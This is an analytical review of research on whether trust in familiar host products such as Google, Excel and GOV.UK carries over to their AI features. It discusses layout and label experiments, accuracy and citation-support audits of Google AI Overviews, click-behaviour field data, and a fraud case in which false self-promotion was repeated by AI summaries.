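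Ross also varied what people believed the aids were. Some participants thought the recommendations came from two students who had done the task before, others from two robots of the same type, and others from two different robots. This made no significant difference to overall trust in the aids, but the effect of a strong companion varied between groups. It raised trust in the weak "student" from 5.40 to 6.30 (g = 0.59). Trust in the weak robot rose from 5.71 to 6.15 when the robots were different, which was not significant, and hardly rose when they matched. Ross had expected the reverse, with matching robots influencing each other most and humans least. Each group had only about 33 people, so I would not rely much on the pattern, but it gives little support to the idea that one machine gains trust because a similar machine beside it works well.

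When Ross paired a 75% reliable robot with a 95% reliable one, people's trust in the two did not differ significantly (6.15 and 6.64). Ross warned that a good machine could hide the inaccuracy of a bad one. Trust in the better robot was also 0.70 points lower than when it was paired with an equally reliable one, so the two ratings had moved towards each other.

Lopez and colleagues found that a reliable part can look better beside an unreliable one, and they cite Ross as having found the same. This applies only to the supposed students. The strong student scored 7.21 beside a weak one and 6.65 beside another strong one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16).

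Participants' behavior gives even less support for an upward effect. Ross measured reliance as the share of trials on which participants agreed with an aid. They agreed with the weak aid about 77% of the time, and pairing it with a strong one made practically no difference (g = 0.01). The only significant change was a drop in agreement with the strong aid, from 85% beside another strong aid to 83% beside a weak one. So participants said they trusted the weak aid more when it was paired with a strong one, but they did not follow it more often. Ross suggests that people may be more cautious in what they do than in what they say. It may also matter that participants rated trust once, from memory, but decided whether to follow the aid on every trial.

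The smart-home study lacked the comparison needed to measure whether reliable rooms raise trust in an unreliable one. Trust in the living room fell to 21 when it shared a voice with three perfect rooms and to 24 when each room had its own voice, so sharing a voice did not protect it. But the assistant told people about every failure as it happened, and AI Overviews do not flag their own errors. In Ross's experiment, where people had to spot errors for themselves, they lowered their agreement with a weak aid much more after an obvious error than after a subtle one. The good reputation of the surrounding parts can influence people more when errors are hard to see, as they are in fluent text.

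In both experiments, the reliable and unreliable parts started with equal track records. Ross's participants first encountered both aids at the same time, and the living room began with the same perfect record as the other rooms. Excel, by contrast, had been adding up columns for decades before Copilot was introduced.

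## Experiments that show the same text in different interfaces or under different labels

Researchers can test whether trust in a familiar product carries over to a text by showing the same text in that product's layout and in a plain window. If it does, people should believe the text more in the product's layout. The test relies on a product people already trust because researchers can't recreate Excel's decades of correct sums in a laboratory.

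### One text in several layouts

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) had 606 people read four short encyclopedia entries, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. They randomly assigned 201 people to ChatGPT's layout, 210 to raw text and 195 to Wikipedia's layout. In every layout, two entries came from Wikipedia and two from ChatGPT, so some people read ChatGPT's text on what looked like a Wikipedia page.

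Participants rated how well adjectives such as "accurate" and "honest" described each text. The median trustworthiness score was 4.25 out of 5 in all three layouts. The median competence score ranged from 4.25 in ChatGPT's layout to 4.33 in Wikipedia's, and no difference between layouts was close to statistically significant (p from 0.455 to 0.998). Huschens and colleagues had calculated that 403 to 480 people would be enough to detect a small effect, so they would very probably have detected a large one. The writing affected ratings more than the layout did, since people found ChatGPT's entries clearer and slightly more engaging than Wikipedia's.

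The experiment doesn't measure calibration, because the texts contained no major errors for readers to believe or reject. The texts deserved their high ratings, and since readers already accepted nearly everything, the experiment could have missed a layout that made them more lenient. The topics probably also limited the layout's influence, since a reader who knows something about Canada can judge a paragraph about it without relying on a logo.

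*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. The experiments presented the same general-knowledge passages as a ChatGPT answer typing itself out, as speech from Alexa or as a static Wikipedia entry. Half the passages each person received contained false statements or contradicted themselves. In both experiments, people were better at telling flawed passages from unflawed ones when they read static text than when they listened to a voice. They were also better with static text than with the typed-out answer in the second experiment (p = 0.029), but that difference was not statistically significant in the first (p = 0.212).

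In the second experiment, Anderl and colleagues also showed some people a chatbot, voice assistant or encyclopedia without a brand name. Brand names made no significant difference to how credible people found the passages (p = 0.973) or how well they told good passages from bad (p = 0.855). Few experiments isolate a product's name this cleanly. But the unbranded encyclopedia still looked like an encyclopedia, so people could have trusted it as a familiar kind of product.

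The participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source when asked about sources in general, but they found the same passages less credible in encyclopedia form. Their trust in encyclopedias therefore did not simply carry over to the text they read in that form.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar pattern among 405 people in Poland, most of them students. Two of their four health texts were false, one promoting urine therapy and the other claiming that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no drugs. People rated the false texts as more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an online article, but a discussion forum had the same effect. The forum had no AI in it, which suggests that the conversational format mattered more than ChatGPT's reputation.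 (A forum also offers the reassurance of other people's experience, so the two layouts may have worked for different reasons.)

Layout seems to matter more when a text is wrong, which may be why Huschens and colleagues found so little effect. These results also suggest that a chat pane in Excel might make errors harder to notice because of its chat format, in which case the same pane in an unknown program would have the same effect. Someone who compared Copilot only with ordinary Excel could easily mistake an effect of the format for an effect of Microsoft's name.

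### The same answer with and without an AI label

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) kept the words the same and changed what people believed about where they came from. In January 2024 they collected Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and climate change. A few weeks later they showed the answers to 4,927 US adults, randomly divided into six groups. One group saw the plain AI answers, without links, and knew that AI had written them. Another saw the same words laid out as a featured snippet, the box in which Google quotes a web page above its ordinary results, and was told that AI had not created them. The other four groups saw the AI answers with something added.

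After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend. The table shows how each group differed from the group that saw plain AI answers. The p-values come from *randomisation inference*, in which they reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often the reshuffled groups differed by as much as the real ones.

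| Version of the answer | Trust | p | Willingness to share | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as traditional search | +0.043 | 0.272 | +0.141 | 0.024 |
| AI, with links to sources | +0.091 | 0.030 | +0.121 | 0.044 |
| AI, with uncertainty highlighting | −0.157 | <0.01 | −0.179 | 0.002 |
| AI, with other users' feedback | +0.018 | 0.640 | +0.022 | 0.676 |
| AI, with an explanation of the feature | −0.011 | 0.766 | +0.011 | 0.852 |

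Li and Aral present only weak evidence for their conclusion that people trust AI search less than traditional search. The 0.043-point gap was barely statistically significant in their main analysis. In the reshuffling check, chance produced a gap that large 27% of the time, and this was the only main result whose significance changed. A likely reason is that the main analysis's standard errors treated all 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine. The check's p-value of 0.272 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so the true gap could be anything from about −0.03 to 0.12, and even 0.12 is small on a seven-point scale.

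The effect on sharing was larger and remained after the check. People may hesitate to pass on an AI answer even when they believe it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also reports that a label lowers perceived accuracy but otherwise has limited effects. Li and Aral's experiment changed the layout along with the label, so either could have caused the difference.

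Two of the nine AI answers happened to contain errors, which gives weak evidence about whether people's trust matched the answers' accuracy. The answer about fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising government spending. The answer about vaccines gave too narrow an age range for a booster. The AI label clearly lowered trust only on the inflation question, so it may have helped people doubt a faulty answer. But one result in nine could stand out by chance, and the label did not reliably lower trust in the faulty vaccine answer.

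Links raised trust whether or not they were valid. For seven of the questions, Li and Aral made a second version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. People trusted these answers only 0.021 points less than the ones with valid links, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.408). Participants in the links group spent about six seconds longer on each question than those who saw plain answers, but apparently didn't use the time to find the bad links. Each altered answer had only one bad link, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would trust an answer as much if all its references were invented.

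Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, a study of 20 people at a British university using Copilot inside Microsoft's Edge browser. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a cited page reliable because it came from an NHS trust. The page was for a course on talking to people in distress, with "thyme" as a mnemonic, but the participant noticed this only when the interviewer asked what the page was about. The participant still thought the answer was probably right because it sounded logical.

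Highlighting lowered trust in Li and Aral's experiment. Some answers had both green highlighting, on statements with valid references, and orange, on statements that other online sources contradicted. Others had only orange. Nobody saw green alone, so the design can't quite support their conclusion that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone would have lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the mixture would have barely changed it. Orange marked disputed claims, so people may have been right to lose some of that trust.

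Feedback from other users did not change trust on average, because favourable and unfavourable figures cancelled out. People trusted an answer 0.213 points less when they read that 5% to 35% of users had found such information helpful than when they read that 65% to 95% had. The percentages were unrelated to the answer, since Li and Aral had picked them at random. Google's own explanation of how the feature works, including its limitations, also did not change trust on average.

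### Whether people notice the label

Li and Aral told every participant whether AI had written the answers. Searchers at home aren't told this, and those who miss the label may read an AI answer as an ordinary search result. People who have little trust in a labelled answer could therefore trust the same answer highly when they don't notice the label. The featured-snippet group, who also read AI text without knowing it, trusted it only about 0.04 points more, which gives a rough idea of the size of the difference. But both groups saw answers from Google, so Google's name could have raised trust equally in both.

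Buchanan and Hickman, in *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?*, found a clearer effect of knowing who wrote a text. Participants who had to guess the author trusted statements more when they thought a human had written them. Those who knew the author were equally sceptical of people and ChatGPT, and were more likely to pay for a fact-check. This suggests that a label can make people check more simply by prompting them to think about authorship. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a study in which people found AI-written mental-health advice more authentic than human advice until they learned its source.

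The nearest evidence on how often people notice labels and other interface cues comes from experiments that asked participants what they had seen. On the Reddit page that Mao and colleagues built, a panel headed "Why this analysis" gave reasons for the AI assistant's output. Of the people shown the panel, 75.4% reported seeing it. A header stated whether the assistant had one function or three, and 90.0% of people recalled this correctly. In Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's study, 49 of the 454 people who had passed the other checks (11%) could not say whether they had just read an article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum. The researchers excluded them, which is normal practice but removes people who would probably miss a label in real life.

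These rates aren't estimates for Google's label, and study participants probably look harder than people in a hurry. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about labels on pictures of faces. Participants saw each face for four seconds, longer than people usually look at an item in a feed or a list of search results, so a label's position may matter more in those settings. The paper also cites evidence that people often treat content without a warning as verified. Someone who has learned that AI answers carry a label but misses it might therefore trust the answer more than if labels didn't exist.

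Surveys show that most people know AI summaries exist. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), a post by Britain's Government Digital Service, cites a figure from the regulator Ofcom that 75% of online adults read them at least sometimes. But people who know about the feature can still overlook it on a particular page, and people who never notice it would report that they never read it.

### When users name the host as their reason

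Product testing at GOV.UK, the British government's website, gives the most direct sign of a host effect. Its staff built a chatbot that draws its answers from the site's guidance. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users played down or dismissed the risk of errors because of the credibility and duty of care they associated with GOV.UK. According to *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), some believed the answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. These users described transferring their trust in the site to the chatbot, but a model can summarise a correct page incorrectly.

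The design team first put a warning on the start page and then gave it a page of its own, but neither worked well enough. They then moved the warnings into the chat, as short messages that appeared one at a time and required users to choose "I understand" or "tell me more". With this version, just under 80% of participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. This was much higher than in earlier rounds, although the question was worded slightly differently then. About one in five participants still didn't understand, even though the warning was hard to miss.

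These users explained why they trusted the chatbot, which a rating scale can't show. But the team did not compare them with people who saw the same answers under an unfamiliar name, and did not report how often anyone accepted a wrong answer. GOV.UK's own later tests put the chatbot's accuracy at 90%, according to LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot*. LITRG, a group that campaigns on tax for people on low incomes, found a lower figure in a smaller test of tax questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) explains that many of the errors GOV.UK counted were incomplete answers. Anyone who thinks the chatbot can't be wrong is trusting it too much at either figure.

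Seymour and colleagues saw no such effect of the company's name. Their participants used Microsoft software at the university, but nothing they said suggested that their history with Microsoft shaped their trust in Copilot, or that they felt differently about OpenAI, with which they had much less history. They treated Copilot as a kind of search engine and brought habits from search, such as watching for paid placement. For these users, the product's category seems to have mattered more than its maker. But only 20 people took part, and none had used Copilot before.

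People can also prefer familiar software without trusting its results more. *Consumer Responses to Generative AI Chatbots Versus Search Engines for Product Evaluation* (2025) reports that because search engines were more familiar than chatbots, people preferred them for product research and were more willing to give them personal information. Yet people rated the chatbot's results as less biased. The paper's explanation is that people who know search engines well also know that they sell advertising.

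GOV.UK's users and Copilot's could both be typical of their products, and the research so far can't settle how common either pattern is. Blanchard and colleagues tabulate 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. Researchers mostly varied features of the answer, such as sources, highlighting and expressions of doubt, though a few cues concerned the kinds of content on which AI tends to fail. None of the studies varied the name of the organisation behind the answer. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the field doesn't yet have the evidence to say whether an organisation's backing makes people scrutinise AI advice less than they would an ordinary search.

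### The missing experiment

While designing their chatbot, the GOV.UK team tried versions with different logos to learn which elements mattered to users. A similar test that randomly assigned users to versions and counted how many right and wrong answers they accepted would be close to the missing experiment.

For a search engine, the experiment needs four versions of one page. Two would use Google's layout and two an unfamiliar one, and each layout would appear once with Google's name and once with an invented name. Everything else would stay the same, including the words, the links, the AI label and whether the text appears all at once. Comparing the two names would show the effect of reputation, and comparing the two layouts would show the effect of a familiar appearance. Repeating all four without the AI label would show whether the label weakens the effect of the name.

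Some answers would have to be wrong, on questions that participants can't answer from memory, and participants should earn money for correct decisions. The researchers would ask beforehand how much each person trusted Google, record who opened a source, and ask at the end who had noticed the label. They would give no feedback until then. If trust transfers from the host, people should accept more wrong answers under Google's name, and the increase should be largest among those who trusted Google most.

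The experiment would be large but feasible. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people switched to wrong AI advice about 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, researchers would need about 1,090 people per version if each person judged one wrong answer. Four versions would take about 4,400 people, slightly fewer than Li and Aral recruited. Detecting a rise to 30% would take only about 290 people per version.

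This design still relies on reputations that people formed before the experiment, and those who trust Google differ from those who don't in many other ways. To isolate the effect of a track record, researchers would have to create one. They could give people an unfamiliar search tool or spreadsheet for several weeks, make it work perfectly for half of them and fail occasionally for the rest, and then add the same AI feature to both versions.

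## Google's AI Overviews: their accuracy and how searchers treat them

No one seems to have run an experiment on whether placing AI answers on Google's results page changes how far people trust them. Some researchers have measured how accurate AI Overviews are, and others have recorded what searchers do when one appears. The two groups studied different searches, so comparing their results can suggest that people trust the overviews too much but can't prove it.

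### From quoted pages to composed answers

Before AI Overviews, Google sometimes answered a question with a featured snippet, which quoted a passage from one web page and linked to that page. A snippet could mislead because the page was wrong or because Google had picked a passage about something else, but anyone who clicked the link would find the quoted words on the page.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) explains that a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes each overview, working alongside the ranking system and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts. The model summarizes the web pages it retrieves and links to those meant to support its summary. Writing new text adds another source of error, because the model can misread a good page, blend pages that disagree or add something that none of them contains. It also makes Google look more like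 the author, and a German court has held the company liable for false overviews (Bonk, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, 2026).

The overview appears under the heading "AI Overview", usually above all the other results, and readers have to click "Show more" to see all of a long one. Under every AI answer, Google warns that AI responses may include mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The warning is the same for right and wrong answers, so it might make people more cautious about overviews in general, but it can't help them tell which ones to doubt.

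Google says it shows an overview when it expects one to add something to the ordinary results and is highly confident in its quality. It withholds them on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but does not publish its criteria. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of trending searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other trending searches. They suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject. If so, overviews appear more often to people who are less able to spot mistakes.

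AI Overviews often cite pages that are not among Google's highest-ranked results. On average, 31.5% of the websites that an overview cited were among the top five results for the same search, and 29.8% were not on the first page. The cited sites scored higher for credibility than the first page as a whole, but slightly lower than the top three results. Still, someone who trusts an overview because Google has always ranked pages well is relying on a record that only partly covers the pages the overview cites.

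### The test for The New York Times

The best-known accuracy test came from Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi ran 4,326 searches using OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the sources backed each of the overview's claims.

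AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

These two measures can move in opposite directions because they cover different parts of the text. GPT-5 checked only the fact that the question asked for, so an overview could give the right year, add three invented details and still count as correct. HallOumi++ checked every claim and failed the whole overview if even one was unsupported. Under this strict standard, an overview with ten claims would pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) if each claim independently had a 95% chance of being supported.

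Some of the errors occurred even though Google had found the right page. One overview cited the website that lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame but said there was no record of his induction. Another used the correct tourism site for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river. A reader who knew that Google had found the right page would have had good reason to trust these wrong answers.

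Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers a fact-checked version with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. This partly answers the complaint about wrong answers, but not the one about what people search for. OpenAI selected questions for SimpleQA that at least one AI model had failed, so the set is harder than a random sample of factual questions. Every question also has one short answer, which makes the set a poor test of advice, since advice can mislead by leaving something out.

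The Decoder's estimate that a 9% error rate means millions of wrong answers every hour assumes that overviews fail as often on everyday searches as on the test questions. The test also did not measure what people would have learned from ordinary search results, so it can't show whether the overviews left them better or worse informed.

The support figures are less certain than the accuracy figures. Oumi was promoting the model that produced them, and its staff checked that model by hand on only 25 accurate overviews. Most links in an overview lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi judged support from that passage, the page's title and its address, so a claim could count as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Google can also produce different overviews for the same search seconds apart, so each result describes one version of the answer.

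### Later audits

Xu and colleagues used trending searches rather than quiz questions. They sent Google 55,393 queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them (13.7%) produced an overview. They then used the language model Grok 4.1 Fast to break the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of every page its overview cited.

The cited pages backed 89.0% of the claims, including 4.4% that they backed only in vaguer terms. The other 11.0% were unsupported: 7.0% did not appear in the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% were points on which the cited pages disagreed. One overview contradicted its source by saying that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, when according to the source the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. All of the claims were supported in 41.9% of overviews, and fewer than half were supported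 in 2.7%.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11.0%. The researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites, so they may have marked a claim as missing from its sources when a cited YouTube video supported it. If those unread pages supported every missing or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Grok's checking seems to have been good, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. In the other two, Grok had rated the claim as better supported than it was.

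Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got much worse results with harder questions. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of realistic health conversations, and 96.4% of them produced an overview. After correcting for mistakes by the model that checked the citations, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no citation.

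The support rates from the three audits are hard to compare directly, because each used different questions and a different test.

| | Questions | Where the checker looked for support | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Short factual questions | The linked passages | 67% of claims |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Every page the overview cited | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | The pages cited for the statement | 57% of cited statements |

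The subject alone does not explain the gap. Health was the best category in the spring audit, with 94.8% of claims supported, though only 74 of its overviews were about health. Those overviews came from popular searches, most of which were probably short, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and some were whole conversations pasted into the search box. The unit of measurement also matters. One unsupported detail may cause a long sentence to be marked unsupported, while a checker that splits the sentence into four claims would mark only one of them unsupported.

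Agnoli and colleagues also measured the quality of the answers. For each question, HealthBench provides a marking scheme written by physicians that gives points for useful content and deducts them for errors. A scheme might award seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and deduct eight for advising a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the overviews, which earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness.

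An overview loses points for leaving out correct information as well as for false statements, so an accuracy score of 54.2% does not mean that 46% of the statements were false. More worryingly, on questions for which physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained such a claim.

Overviews were also more likely to have no links, and so no source to open, when the risk was higher. The researchers found no links in 17.6% of overviews for questions they classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones. Questions whose overviews had no links were longer on average, so question length may be part of the reason.

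### Why an unsupported claim can be true

An unsupported claim can still be true, because support depends only on the cited pages. One overview in the spring audit said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the website AXS. The claim counted as unsupported because none of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but that gives no reason to think it was false.

Xu and colleagues found support for only 48.2% of claims in their climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches. The overviews used Google's live weather data, and the forecast had changed by the time the researchers' software read the cited pages, often hours or days later. Many of the "unsupported" temperatures were probably correct when Google displayed them.

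An overview can also faithfully repeat a page that is wrong, and checking it against its sources cannot catch a mistake they share. In Oumi's test, Google gave the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum as 1987 instead of 1986. It had drawn on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave conflicting information.

In the February round, about 91 of every 100 overviews gave the right answer, and 39 were both right and fully supported. The other 52 correct overviews each had at least one unsupported claim. Counting those 52 as wrong would raise the error rate from 9% to 61%, a large exaggeration, because an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Some of their claims may still be false, though, because GPT-5 checked only the fact that the question asked for.

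In the health audit, an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. Errors by the two checking models could have hidden a weak relationship, but the result suggests that a well-sourced overview isn't necessarily more accurate.

Unsupported claims still matter because links are supposed to let readers check the answer. If the linked source doesn't contain the claim, a reader who opens it spends time without learning whether the claim is true. The link alone may also reassure readers who don't open it, as it apparently did in Li and Aral's experiment.

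### What searchers do when an overview appears

In July 2025 the Pew Research Center reported, from browsing data, that Google users clicked links less often when an AI summary appeared in the results. Browsing data alone can't show that the summary was the reason, because Google decides which searches get one, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have intended to open a website.

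Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, solved this problem by removing overviews at random. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser and had them install an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. For 396 people the results page stayed as it was. For another 374 the extension deleted any overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. (The rest used Google's chatbot-style AI Mode, and so many of them dropped out or found ways around it that the researchers treat their results as exploratory.)

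Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the overview clicked through to 0.38 websites on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose overview had been deleted. The overviews therefore cut clicks by 38%, and they raised the share of searches with no click to an outside website from 54% to 72%. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the deletion caused the difference.

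Overviews at the top of the page cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while those lower down made practically no difference. Google chose the positions, so the searches in the two cases may have differed in other ways. But we would expect position to matter if people tend to read from the top and stop when they have an answer, whether AI or a person wrote it.

AI Overviews were missing from 374 people's search pages for two weeks, but more than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to their page or weren't sure. This is indirect evidence that many searchers don't think of the overview as separate from the rest of the page, which is one of the conditions for trust in Google to spread to it. Or they may have noticed that the overview was missing and assumed that Google had nothing to show, since most searches have no overview anyway.

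### Why fewer clicks do not prove overtrust

Before AI Overviews, people mostly clicked a result to find an answer. If the answer is already on the page, they have less reason to click, however much they trust it. They can also compare the overview with the extracts under the other results, which click counts do not record. Many of the remaining clicks are probably for buying something or reading further.

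Evidence of overtrust would have to show which answers people leave unchecked. Suppose 9 out of 100 overviews are wrong, and people open a website after 28 of the 100 searches, as they did in the experiment. If they click without regard to accuracy, they will leave about 6.5 of the wrong answers unchecked (72% of 9). If they are very good at sensing when an overview is wrong, their 28 clicks could include all 9. In both cases, 72% of searches end without a click, but people leave wrong answers unchecked only in the first. Agarwal and Sen did not record whether the overviews were right, so their results fit either case.

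The researchers also tested whether trust changed the effect of the overviews on clicks. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. When overviews were visible, people who gave a 4 or 5 clicked 0.098 fewer websites per search than people who gave lower ratings. When overviews were hidden, the gap was only 0.022. This would fit with trusting people being readier to accept the overview, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. The trust question was also about AI in general, not about Google.

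The visits that sites lost to AI Overviews were probably much like the ones that remained. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) describes an updated experiment in which overviews made no measurable difference to how long the remaining visits lasted, how often people returned to the search page afterwards, or how often they left a site straight away. If overviews had mainly spared people useless visits, the remaining ones should have been longer and less likely to end with a return to the search page. Some of the lost visits might still have corrected a wrong answer, while others might only have repeated a right one.

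People with and without overviews gave almost identical ratings to Google Search overall, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. These ratings may not show whether the overviews helped or harmed them, because people who never discover that an answer was wrong have no reason to give a lower rating.

### What searchers say about trust

A May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults comes closest to asking separately about trust in Google Search and trust in its AI Overviews. It found that 41.1% trusted AI Overviews about as much as Google's ordinary results, 31% trusted them more, and 27.9% trusted them less (Tobitt, 2025, *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*). The marketing agency NP Digital commissioned the survey, and Google has since changed the model that writes the overviews.

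The largest group said they trust the overview and the ordinary results equally. That fits a host effect, in which people hold one attitude towards everything on Google's page, but people who had compared the two and found them about equally good would give the same answer. Trusting the overview more than the ordinary results isn't necessarily a mistake, because those results include plenty of unreliable pages.

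Noticing errors may explain some of the distrust. Of the respondents, 25.3% said they had noticed major errors in overviews, close to the share who trusted them less. Tobitt points out the similarity, but the published percentages don't show whether these were the same people. If they were, it would suggest that people can judge overviews separately from the rest of Google once they have noticed a mistake in one.

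People's accounts of how often they click links are harder to reconcile with their behavior. In the survey, 43.8% said they clicked a link every time or often after reading an overview, and only 4.4% said never. In the field experiment, people clicked through to a website after 28% of searches with an overview. These results don't contradict each other, because the samples differ and words like "often" are vague, but they are a reason to be careful with surveys in which people say they always check.

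More recent figures come from the field experiment, whose participants initially rated their trust in AI-generated information at about 3.4 out of 5 on average. Two weeks later, people who had seen overviews and people who hadn't still gave similar ratings. Overviews changed people's behavior without measurably changing their stated trust in AI. This is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, but two weeks is also a short time for attitudes to change.

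### A false identity with Google as the witness

A 2026 criminal case involves people who did check. Federal prosecutors in Oregon accuse Daejon Love, 35, of posing as an American football player for the San Francisco 49ers, or as a wealthy property investor, and persuading women he met on dating apps to put money into investments that did not exist. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) gives the alleged total as about $1.3 million from 26 identified victims. According to an FBI affidavit, Love filmed himself appearing to sign a contract with the NFL, but the league and the team told investigators they had never employed him.

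Some of the women grew suspicious and looked Love up. According to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), his posts meant that "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player. He also seems to have used these results as evidence. Revolt reports that the Los Angeles Times reviewed an Instagram story in which he showed an AI Overview describing him as a receiver for the team, then said, "That's Google. That's not me, that's Google."

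Prosecutors say Love posted false claims about himself, and software that summarises the web repeated them. This did not require breaking into Google's systems. An overview like that could pass every test of whether its sources support it, because the pages it drew on may have contained the same claims. Following the usual advice to check what a stranger tells you would have led back to Love's own posts.

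A grand jury has since indicted Love for conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty on 13 October, and his trial is due to start on 15 December 2026, according to News Radio 1190 KEX's *Fake 49er Indicted In Fraud Case* (2026). Even if the allegations are true, it is unclear how many of the women saw an AI answer or whether it settled their doubts. They had seen photographs, videos and bank balances that prosecutors say were fake, and many believed they were in a relationship with him.

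According to the court document, search engines were to blame as well as AI, so ordinary results may have misled some of the women too. But an ordinary result would have shown whose page it was, so a woman who found only his Instagram profile could see that the claim came from him. The overview presented it as fact on Google's own page.

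## What searchers do when the AI answer is wrong

Agarwal and Sen counted how often searchers clicked, but they could not tell whether the answers people left unchecked were wrong. Other researchers ran experiments in which they knew when the AI was wrong, often because they had introduced the errors themselves. None of them varied the host product, so their results show what happens when people trust a wrong answer, but not whether the host product led them to trust it.

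### Taking the first answer

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. Five times, participants compared two SUVs and had to pick the one with more cargo space for its length. The researchers randomly gave them either an ordinary search engine, built on Microsoft's Bing, or an AI search tool that answered in prose without links. The experiment took place in spring 2023, so the AI tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

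For the first four choices, the AI usually gave the right measurements. The fifth choice always included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, because the AI tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
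| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |

While the AI was right, people took half the time and were just as accurate. On the fifth choice, all 27 people who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and all 24 who received a right answer chose the right one. Whether the AI answered correctly depended largely on how people worded the query. Most of those who asked once and got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who asked once and got a right answer had tended to rephrase it. Nobody went back to question a wrong answer. AI users rated their results as reliable as the other group rated theirs, so they apparently hadn't noticed the error.

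The gap between 93% and 47% doesn't show that people trust AI more than websites, because the ordinary searchers may also have believed the first page they opened, which happened to be correct. The AI users had no links to follow and could only ask the same tool again. Participants' pay didn't depend on choosing correctly, and Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that some may have thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer.

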